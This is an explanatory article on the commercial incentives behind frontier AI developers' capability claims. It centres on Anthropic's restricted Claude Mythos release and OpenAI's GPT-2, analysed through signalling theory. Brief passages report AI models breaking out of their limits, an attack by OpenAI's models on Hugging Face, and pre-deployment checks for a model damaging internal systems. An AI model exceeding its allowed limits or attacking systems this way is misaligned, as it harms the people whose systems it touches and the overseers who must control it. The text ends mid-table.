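# Commercial incentives behind capability signalling by frontier AI developers

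## What developers signal, to whom, and when a signal can be believed

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms. They know much more about their models than anyone else does, and they decide how much to disclose. A capability signal is any act by a developer that changes what others believe about how powerful its models are. Examples include publishing a test score, warning a government that a model could help criminals, and declining to sell a model. Economists have studied such signals since the 1970s, mostly in settings such as hiring, where one side knows its own quality and the other has to guess.

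Observers mainly explain the developers' conduct as marketing, as sincere caution, or as a political strategy for obtaining favourable rules. They disagree partly about motive, which nobody outside the companies can observe. But much of the dispute depends on who gains or loses what when a developer makes a claim, and on whether a developer with a weaker model could have made the same claim just as easily. Both questions are easier to study than motive.

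### The launch of Claude Mythos Preview

The most closely documented case is Anthropic's launch of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. With the model, Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026), a document that reports a model's tests, abilities and risks. The *System Card* states that before staff began using the model, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's internal systems, a step it had not taken with any earlier model.

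The public learned of Mythos by accident on 26 March, when the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable store. In one of them, a draft announcement, the company described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and planned to give organisations that defend software a head start. A spokesperson confirmed that the model existed and called it "a step change".

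The official announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on 7 April. In it, the company said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It chose a restricted release, giving the model only to selected organisations. Eleven launch partners joined Anthropic in the programme: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, but only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and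 gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits were used up, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are fragments of text).

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions, had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview. It concluded overall under this policy that catastrophic risks remained low. The company decided separately to hold the model back, largely because of the model's hacking skills.

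By 22 May, about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The update added that no developer, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency would join. The next day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The company also repeated that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else yet had the safeguards needed for a general release.

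One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and said its safeguards were now robust enough. The model is newer than Mythos Preview and comes in two configurations. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. The classifiers divert these requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data. The other configuration, Claude Mythos 5, has some of those safeguards lifted and went to the Glasswing partners. Both cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the Preview's price, although Fable 5 was still twice as expensive as Anthropic's Opus models, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out.

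The two announcements were nine weeks apart. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped eventually to offer models of this class to all its users, once it had the safeguards. A US export-control order later interrupted access to both models for a time. On 1 September the company released upgrades to both, again opening one, Fable 5.1, to everyone and limiting the other, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a wider programme that has three tiers of access and takes applications from security professionals.

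### Why outsiders cannot easily judge a model

Outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, but nearly everyone else had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners chose to report, partly because they could not use the model themselves. Anthropic announced the model six weeks after its first internal use, and even then only the chosen organisations could try it. General release only partly solves this problem, because users see a model's answers but learn little about the model itself. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

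Standard tests also become less informative as models improve. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's own security researchers, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), reported that the model scored so close to the maximum on most of their existing tests that these could no longer measure its progress. Tests built on known flaws have a further weakness, since a model may simply remember the answer from its training data. The team therefore turned to zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. Finding these is better evidence of skill, but a responsible developer cannot publish that evidence until somebody has repaired the software, and at the time of the announcement more than 99% of the flaws had no patch. The researchers conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". Even an entirely candid company would face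 this problem, because the most convincing evidence of hacking ability is also the most dangerous to share.

### The audiences and the forms of signal

The people who receive these signals can help or harm a developer in different ways. Investors supply the money for computing power and can withhold it or insist on a lower valuation. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026) noted that Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, a day after revealing that it had confidentially filed for a possible initial public offering. The expansion also came soon after a $65 billion funding round that valued the company at nearly $1 trillion. At that size, a one per cent change in investors' valuation of the company is about $10 billion.

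Customers bring revenue and can take it to a competitor. The files that leaked in March included plans for a two-day retreat at an English country manor where, according to Nolan, the chief executives of European companies were to try unreleased Claude capabilities. Recruits matter because skilled researchers are scarce. They have reason to prefer a laboratory they believe is ahead, and current employees can leave if they come to distrust their laboratory.

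Rivals are an odder audience, since a developer rarely wants to help them. They can respond to a signal by speeding up their own research or by copying the developer's restraint. A few days after the Mythos announcement, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI was planning a phased release of its own security-focused system to a small group of partners. By June, according to Axios, OpenAI was giving unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners.

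Governments can buy a model, regulate it or forbid its sale. Anthropic had warned US officials about Mythos weeks before the launch. After the news came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called leaders of the largest US banks to an emergency meeting. *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, by the lawyer Katherine Forrest (2026), describes that meeting and a separate call to technology executives. The public has the least direct influence over developers. It can trust or distrust them and press politicians to act.

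A public statement reaches all these groups at once. A developer might want to tell customers that its model is extraordinarily powerful and regulators that it is quite safe, but regulators read product announcements and customers read safety reports. A claim that raises the share price may also draw regulatory scrutiny.

Capability signals take several forms, and the Mythos family provides examples of each. Benchmark scores are results on a fixed set of tasks. In one such test, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. Demonstrations show a model doing something a layperson can grasp. Anthropic published a recording of Fable 5 completing the video game Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone, and quoted the payments company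 Stripe as saying that the model had finished in a day a software migration that would have taken a team over two months. Solved problems are results that specialists did not have before. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview to find an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme.

System cards are long and technical (the one for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages), but they also signal capability, because a company cannot explain why it worries about a model without describing what the model can do. Danger warnings signal capability more briefly. OpenAI issued one in February 2026, when it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model with "high capability" for cybersecurity tasks under its own safety framework. Developers also signal capability by restricting a model's release. Partners then often add their own claims. For example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude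 Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) presented the model to selected cloud customers on launch day as "a fundamentally new model class".

### Cheap talk, costly signals and verifiable disclosure

Economists start from the weakest kind of message, cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, showed that such talk can be informative, with the example of a company that must place a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and overwhelmed in one above it, she has no reason to lie, and the company can simply ask her. If the demanding job is better paid and nobody can easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whatever the truth is, and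 the company learns nothing from her claim. If she would like to exaggerate only a little, vague statements can still carry some information, though less as the temptation grows.

A developer benefits from telling investors it has the best model in the world whether or not that is true, so investors learn little from the claim. The same claim is more credible when the developer makes it to engineers who will use the model every day and cancel within a month if it disappoints them, because it gains little by misleading them.

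It is harder to say when a developer's warning that its model is dangerous can be believed. If admitting danger brought only regulation and lost sales, no developer would do it falsely, and listeners could believe the warning even though it takes no money or effort to make. But if buyers and investors take "dangerous" to mean "powerful", a company with an ordinary model also has a reason to say it. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) states that cheap talk of any kind conveys no information when the speaker wants the same reaction from the listener whatever the truth. Whether danger warnings fall under that rule depends on what developers actually gain and lose by making them.

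A costly signal is an act that conveys information because it would not be worthwhile for someone for whom the message is false. The classic analysis, Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), considers two kinds of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. The employer cannot tell them apart but can see their education, and pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level y* and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* costs the less productive worker y* and the more productive worker y*/2. The less productive worker does not pursue it if 1 > 2 − y*, or y* > 1, and the more productive worker does if 2 − y*/2 > 1, or y* < 2. Any level between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education does not raise productivity in this model.

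Stated generally, the condition is

cost to the strong type < benefit of being believed < cost to the weak type.

Take a developer with a strong model, for which some act costs 2, and a developer with a weak model, for which the same act costs 8. What listeners learn from the act depends on how much it is worth to be believed:

| Benefit of being believed | Strong developer's net gain | Weak developer's net gain | Who acts | What listeners learn |
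|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −7 | Neither | Nothing |
| 5 | 3 | −3 | Only the strong one | Which model is strong |
| 9 | 7 | 1 | Both | Nothing |

Expense alone does not make a signal credible. If the act cost both developers 4 and the benefit were 5, both would do it, and the act would not distinguish them. A signal that works when the stakes are modest can also fail when they rise, because bluffing eventually becomes worthwhile even at the higher cost the bluffer pays.

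A developer that restricts a release gives up revenue, but this sacrifice does not make the release a credible signal of capability, because a company gives up less by withholding a mediocre model than by withholding an excellent one. The risk of exposure, however, is greater for a developer that exaggerates. If Mythos Preview had been ordinary, some 50 organisations, several with first-rate security teams, could have noticed. Glasswing's credibility as a capability signal therefore depends more on who received the model than on who did not. Even this evidence should be discounted somewhat, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to the model through their cloud services and are not disinterested judges.

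Holding a model back might also reveal the developer's priorities rather than the model's power. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) describes a second type of costly signal, in which the act costs everyone the same and only the benefits differ. If holding a model back costs 5, a company that values preventing misuse at 8 will do it, but one that values it at 2 will not. An observer who sees only the restraint cannot tell whether it reflects power or priorities, if either.

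None of this requires the sender to intend a signal. Spence remarked that employers can learn from a student's education even if the student doesn't think of it as signalling. He also limited his model to people who enter the market rarely, because frequent entrants have a reputation to protect, and the fear of losing it can partly replace signalling costs. Frontier developers return to the market every few months, so reputation may play this role for them.

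Verifiable disclosure is evidence that outsiders can check, which a developer can withhold but cannot fake. Wojtowicz and DeDeo borrow two requirements for such proofs from cryptography: an honest claimant can always convince the checker, and a dishonest one almost never can. The repaired software flaws described in the Mythos announcement come close to meeting both. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and any competent programmer can read the code and confirm that the flaw was real. But readers still have to rely on Anthropic for the claims that the model found it without human help and that the search cost under $20,000, since neither can be confirmed from the code.

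For flaws without a patch, Carlini and colleagues published only hashes of their documents about them, and promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the software's maintainers. A hash is a short string computed from a document so that nobody can change the document later without detection. The hashes show that Anthropic held particular documents in April, but outsiders can't judge the quality of those documents until they are released. Anthropic also blacked out parts of the public version of its risk report on Mythos Preview and promised to show them to some external reviewers, who would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

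Silence can also be informative. If listeners know that a developer has evidence and no good reason to hide it, they can fairly assume that the evidence is unflattering. But Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, because publishing them would help attackers. Its silence about them is therefore not evidence for or against its claims, which remain hard to assess. Anthropic reported that by 22 May maintainers had patched 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws it had disclosed to them in open-source software. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the data and objected that the company was in effect asking the world to trust it.

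## The view that warnings of danger are marketing

Schneier distrusted Anthropic's data, but other critics distrust the warnings themselves, which they regard as a way to sell the product. After the model's general release in June 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company's leaders had followed the same routine for seven years: "Scare, hype, release. And repeat." By his account, Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous to release and held hushed meetings in Washington, its valuation jumped, and two months later anyone could pay to use the model. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing".

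Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be an alarm and an advertisement at once. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio offered two reasons why fear would sell. AI companies need vast sums of money, which only a vastly powerful technology would justify, and a buyer may reason that software able to end civilisation can "surely handle some work emails".

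Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that talk of extinction is a demand for unprecedented investment. Paris Marx argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI agents also win press coverage. Most of these critics are on the political left, but others share their suspicion. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* observed that many of the industry's fiercest critics would agree with David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that such "fear-mongering" is self-serving because it makes the companies seem more valuable.

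The phenomenon is often called criti-hype. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, credits the word to Lee Vinsel, a science and technology scholar at Virginia Tech. Vinsel introduced it in 2021 for criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" about a technology. One of the paper's examples is a US senator who worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to spot dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. The scientific case that software can read emotions this way is weak, so such a warning endorses the manufacturers' claims.

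The senator had nothing to sell, which fits the original sense of criti-hype as a mistake outsiders make when they take a company's claims too literally. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) extended the word to companies that warn about their own products, which he called "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". Vinsel had already moved in this direction by June 2023, when he appeared in an episode of VICE's *CYBER* (2023) titled "Big tech wants you to think AI will kill us all". This wider sense attributes a motive to the companies, which requires separate evidence.

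The critics rarely set their reasoning out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. People who believe that a model is dangerous will conclude that it is powerful.
2. A reputation for power attracts capital and customers.
3. A developer that withholds a model because of its dangers also prevents outsiders from checking its power.
4. The developer releases the model later anyway, so it gives up little by waiting.

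If all four premises hold, a developer can profit from a warning regardless of what its model can do, and listeners learn very little from the warning. None of the premises concerns whether the developer believes its own warning.

### GPT-2 as the precedent

Marcus dated the routine to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user supplied. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the release of a version less than a tenth of that size. The company withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse and spam.

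The GPT-2 announcement was less boastful than its reputation suggests. The model set records on several language tests, but OpenAI described its results in summarising and translation as far from the best available. OpenAI also reported that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics and sometimes described fires burning under water. It called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and expected that some researchers could reproduce the model. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. The post ended by inviting readers excited about cutting-edge language models to apply for jobs.

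People disagreed immediately about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release, though its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that researchers have to consider how others will misuse what they publish.

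OpenAI then released the model in stages (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. By then, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, and two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling had done so by August. A student in Munich planned to publish his own copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Larger models from other developers were already available when OpenAI released the full version, and OpenAI said it had completed the stages partly to provide a test case for others.

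Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, monitored public forums for the misuse that OpenAI had feared. They found people discussing it but almost no sign of anyone attempting it. They attributed the discussion, which had faded by mid-May, to the media attention that followed the first announcement, so the warning itself may have given some people the idea. The lack of observed misuse does not prove that the original fear was baseless, because the public had only the smaller versions during those nine months, and the team acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

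Marcus is right that some of the same people were involved. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark signed the GPT-2 announcement and later helped found Anthropic. The GPT-2 release also followed the sequence of alarm, publicity and release, but it produced no sales because OpenAI gave the full model away. If OpenAI gained anything commercially in 2019, it was attention and perhaps recruits.

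*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release after the controversy. Staged release can fail for practical reasons. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, but the model's files leaked 12 days later.

### Why withholding is weak evidence of power

Withholding a model costs an honest developer more than a bluffer, whereas a costly signal must cost the bluffer more to be credible. Suppose one developer could earn 10 by selling an excellent model, and another could earn 1 by selling a mediocre one. Assume for now that nobody outside will ever see either model. Each developer can withhold its model and announce that it is too dangerous to sell, but doing so costs the first developer 10 and the second only 1.

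| Benefit of being believed | Net gain from withholding an excellent model | Net gain from withholding a mediocre model | Who withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −9.5 | −0.5 | Neither |
| 5 | −5 | 4 | Only the developer with the mediocre model |
| 15 | 5 | 14 | Both |

The developer with the excellent model never withholds it when the developer with the weaker model would release, whereas at middling levels of benefit only the developer with the weaker model withholds. A listener who knew nothing else and thought the developer cared only about money should therefore think slightly less of a model on hearing that it is being withheld. GPT-2 is an extreme case, since a developer that intends to give a model away loses no sales by delaying it.

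Outside testing makes bluffing less attractive. Suppose selected partners would expose a mediocre model nine times out of ten, and its developer would then lose 20 in reputation. This adds an expected loss of 18, raising the total loss from bluffing from 1 to 19. The honest developer's loss is still 10. If being believed is worth 15, only the developer with the excellent model now withholds.

Releasing a withheld model later also helps distinguish honest warnings from bluffs, although Marcus treats it as a sign that the warning was marketing. If the developers keep their models off the market for only a fifth of the models' selling life, the lost sales shrink from 10 to 2 and from 1 to 0.2. The total cost is then 2 for the honest developer and 18.2 for the bluffer, so withholding separates them whenever being believed is worth between 2 and 18.2. A general release also lets many more people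 test the earlier claims. On this reasoning, a developer is suspect if it announces a frightening model and never lets anybody use it.

Much depends on whether the partners can speak freely. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that early testers might appear to risk losing access if they shared unflattering results, and suggested that a neutral board, not the developer, should choose them. OpenAI chose its four GPT-2 partners itself and signed legal agreements with them, but it still published findings that made the model look less impressive. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and a version half its size scored 6.72, so most of the persuasive power was already public by August. More worryingly, partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies reported that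 extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their ideologies.

The other requirement is that being exposed harms the bluffer. Marcus in effect complains that it does not. In his account, journalists who had watched the GPT-2 alarm come to little were just as alarmed seven years later by a warning from some of the same people. If audiences forget, the loss of 20 in the example shrinks towards zero and bluffing becomes worthwhile again. Jones thinks audiences do remember, and that this is the harm. He writes that when a new catastrophe is announced, he can no longer tell whether it is real or whether a share sale is near.

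The Mythos case meets these requirements only in part. Fable 5, the model Anthropic put on sale, is newer than the withheld model and diverts hacking requests, so the ability that Anthropic had called too dangerous stayed restricted. This answers part of the charge made by Marcus, who wrote as if Anthropic had added "some guardrails" to the withheld model and sold it. But the restriction also means that ordinary users still can't check that ability. Two graduate students can no longer build a copy of a withheld model, as they could in 2019, so the main witnesses are the Glasswing partners and a few official testers.

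The fourth premise is weaker evidence of bad faith than it appears, because a cynical company would release its model once it had the publicity it wanted, and a cautious one would release it once the safeguards were ready. An observer who sees only the release cannot tell which happened.

### Whether danger sells

Some dangers do imply that a model is powerful. The skill needed to find a software flaw and attack it also helps in repairing it, so a bank that hears a model is dangerously good at hacking learns something about its value for defence. But products can also be dangerous because they work badly. Emotion-recognition software can harm job applicants because it cannot read emotions. GPT-2 worried OpenAI because it wrote passable text cheaply, which is a modest capability.

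Companies may also frighten people by losing control of their models. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) reports a discussion in which TechCrunch's editors disagreed about how to interpret this. Kirsten Korosec thought that accounts of models breaking out of their limits could unintentionally display ability, since people don't fear losing control of a weak system. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face, did not look like packaged publicity and suggested that the companies did not fully understand how their models behave. A cautious corporate customer could easily agree with O'Kane and choose another supplier.

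Serazio's own research does not fit well with his thesis that danger is the sales pitch. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Other advertisements he mentions show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. In their commercials, the companies seem to sell convenience. Investors may like a different message, but the thesis would then be narrower.

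The evidence that warnings attract money is thin. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that talk of extinction had increased investment and found none. Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, while such talk was spreading, but they thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had caused both the investment and the worry. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in development. He is therefore not a neutral party, but the point about causation doesn't depend on his neutrality.

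Swoboda and colleagues also noted that executives in the tobacco and energy industries have typically played risks down. The comparison is limited because skill at hacking is a sign of a superior model, while causing lung cancer does not suggest a superior cigarette. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) describes a closer parallel in AI research, where funding rewards people for exaggerating how fast and inventive their work is while playing down concerns about safety. Its examples of hype are boasts, including a case in which the Chinese company Baidu cheated on a standard image-recognition test to improve its marketing. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues read this as a sign that the company wanted less discussion of harm, but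 a company might also welcome warnings it writes itself and fear those from other sources.

More recent evidence supports the critics more. In September 2026, Emily Peck reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) that the prospect of an AI apocalypse was proving "surprisingly bullish". Korosec likewise suggested that the market might value a company more highly because its models seemed dangerous. When Anthropic went public in November, it warned of existential risks to humanity in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to buyers of its shares. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reported that investors bought the shares anyway. But securities law requires companies to disclose such risks, so these warnings were not a marketing choice. The sale also shows only that the warnings did not deter investors,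 while the second premise requires that the warnings attracted them.

Warnings have also caused Anthropic trouble. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026) described a letter of 14 October in which Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, cited the company's recent warnings and asked it to pause its share sale. Levine argued that a company calling for slower AI development should show the same caution about its own listing. Only about $7 million of the more than $325 billion in pension funds he oversees was invested in Anthropic, and the sale went ahead. In August the technology investor Gavin Baker had complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was feeding public hostility to AI and data centre construction. Amodei replied, in a response reproduced by Willison (2026), that the hostility came mainly from a long-standing distrust of companies and governments, and that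 a "glitzy marketing campaign" with a positive spin, which some people had urged on Anthropic, would not win back trust.

### Benefit and sincerity

Even if warnings do bring in money, the people who issue them may be sincere, and most of the critics allow for this. Serazio says that the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". Korosec thought that many of the researchers and executives were probably worried. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists publicity and investment among the benefits that companies draw from talk of extinction, and adds that well-meaning academics can promote those companies' interests unintentionally. Jones himself considers it a serious risk that AI could help build biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and objects that exaggeration makes such risks harder to take seriously.

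Marcus goes further and describes a deliberate performance, writing that Anthropic "played the media like a fiddle". His evidence is that some of the same people followed the same sequence twice. But their record would look the same if they had worried about misuse since 2019 and kept building better models. Nobody needs to have planned the commercial benefit either. If investors like to hear that AI is the most momentous technology in history, they will tend to fund founders who believe it.

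A sacrifice by the speaker would be better evidence of sincerity. Anthony Ha, another of the TechCrunch editors, thought that Coxon differed from executives who talk about risk because he had given up his job over his opinion. Critics once similarly accused Elon Musk of raising alarms about AI to increase sales. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers that Musk had donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the accusation, and concludes that the charge "falls flat". That conclusion is too strong, because the donation is some evidence that Musk was worried but cannot rule out that his later warnings also served his businesses.

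People who dismiss the warnings as marketing also have interests. Altman competes with Anthropic for customers, investors and staff. If buyers come to believe that Anthropic's model is far better than its rivals, OpenAI loses business. He therefore has reason to say that this belief rests on fear whether or not it does, so his saying it is little evidence that it does. OpenAI has also warned about the dangers of its own models, from GPT-2 to a coding model whose hacking ability it warned about in February 2026. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that within one fortnight both companies had published warnings about frontier AI, launched flagship models and filed confidentially to go public. That timing counts equally against both companies, but it is weak evidence against either, because companies that discuss risk constantly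 and release a model every few months will often do both in the same fortnight.

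## The view that warnings and restraint are sincere

The simplest explanation of the warnings is that developers believe AI could do enormous harm, which would also explain why they hold models back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He said Anthropic therefore set out to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its competitors would have to compete on safety too. He called this a "race to the top", and said the company had kept warning about risks even when accused of hype.

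This reasoning explains why someone might fear a technology and build it anyway. It also means that continuing to build is not evidence for or against a company's sincerity, because sincere and cynical companies would both do so. Better evidence is what people said before they had anything to sell and what they have since given up.

### Warnings that came before the revenue

Some of the warnings date from before the companies existed, when neither Altman nor Amodei had a chatbot to advertise. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), a blog post written before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his own work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded.

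The early dates of the warnings are weaker evidence of sincerity than they seem, because the worry already coexisted with commercial interest. In June 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, told an interviewer that AI would most likely end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, relayed the remark along with Altman's suggestion that the US president commit perhaps $100 billion to safety research. OpenAI began later that year as a nonprofit that needed donors and researchers, and talk of danger could attract both. The record still rules out the crudest version of the marketing view, in which companies invented the danger to sell chatbots.

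People who don't run AI companies have given similar warnings. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to the subject that predates ChatGPT, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned of "species-ending problems". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). None of them earns anything when a buyer decides that Claude is powerful. Their agreement shows that informed people can sincerely hold this fear, which makes it more likely that people inside the companies do too. But it is not direct evidence of what those people believe, and outsiders who worry about the newest models rely partly on what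 the developers report.

### Staff who leave and staff who stay

Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence because it cost him money. He had worked for three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Someone who wanted to profit from frightening the public would have waited. Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, which could gain if people came to think AI immensely powerful, but he accused OpenAI of the same recklessness. Mills pointed out that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had presumably collected their shares first.

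Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

Neither man complained that the safety work is a sham. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the work is real but inadequate to the pressure around it, and that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected the pressure to make companies cut corners. His testimony therefore supports the view that his former colleagues are sincere, but it offers little reassurance about their employers.

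In posts quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers express fear privately but soften their phrasing for the press "to sound sensible". If the warnings were a sales technique, executives ought to sound more frightened in public than in private. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise very capable AI systems, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Outsiders can't check either statement, and Marks still works for the company. Axios' reporters had spoken to dozens of people inside the developers over several months and found them increasingly "spooked", but the reporters also described the warnings as impossible to validate.

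Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, and said that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (roughly, ensuring that systems far more capable than people do what people intend). It is hard to see why a company preparing to sell shares would want anyone to read that. Within a day or so, Senator Bernie Sanders was citing AI developers' own admissions in support of a bill to pause AI development. If the statements were meant as advertising, they also helped the case for a law that could harm the company's business.

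### Four ways to pay for a promise

Individuals can be sincere on their own account, but judging a company's sincerity requires some idea of what the company itself has put at risk. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, addresses this problem. Spence's workers used costly signals to show ability, while this report examines costly signals of intention. It defines them as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to keep its word. However, it also counts some costs that the sender incurs whether or not it keeps its word, because it uses a scheme from the political scientist Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which sorts signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

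| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example in AI |
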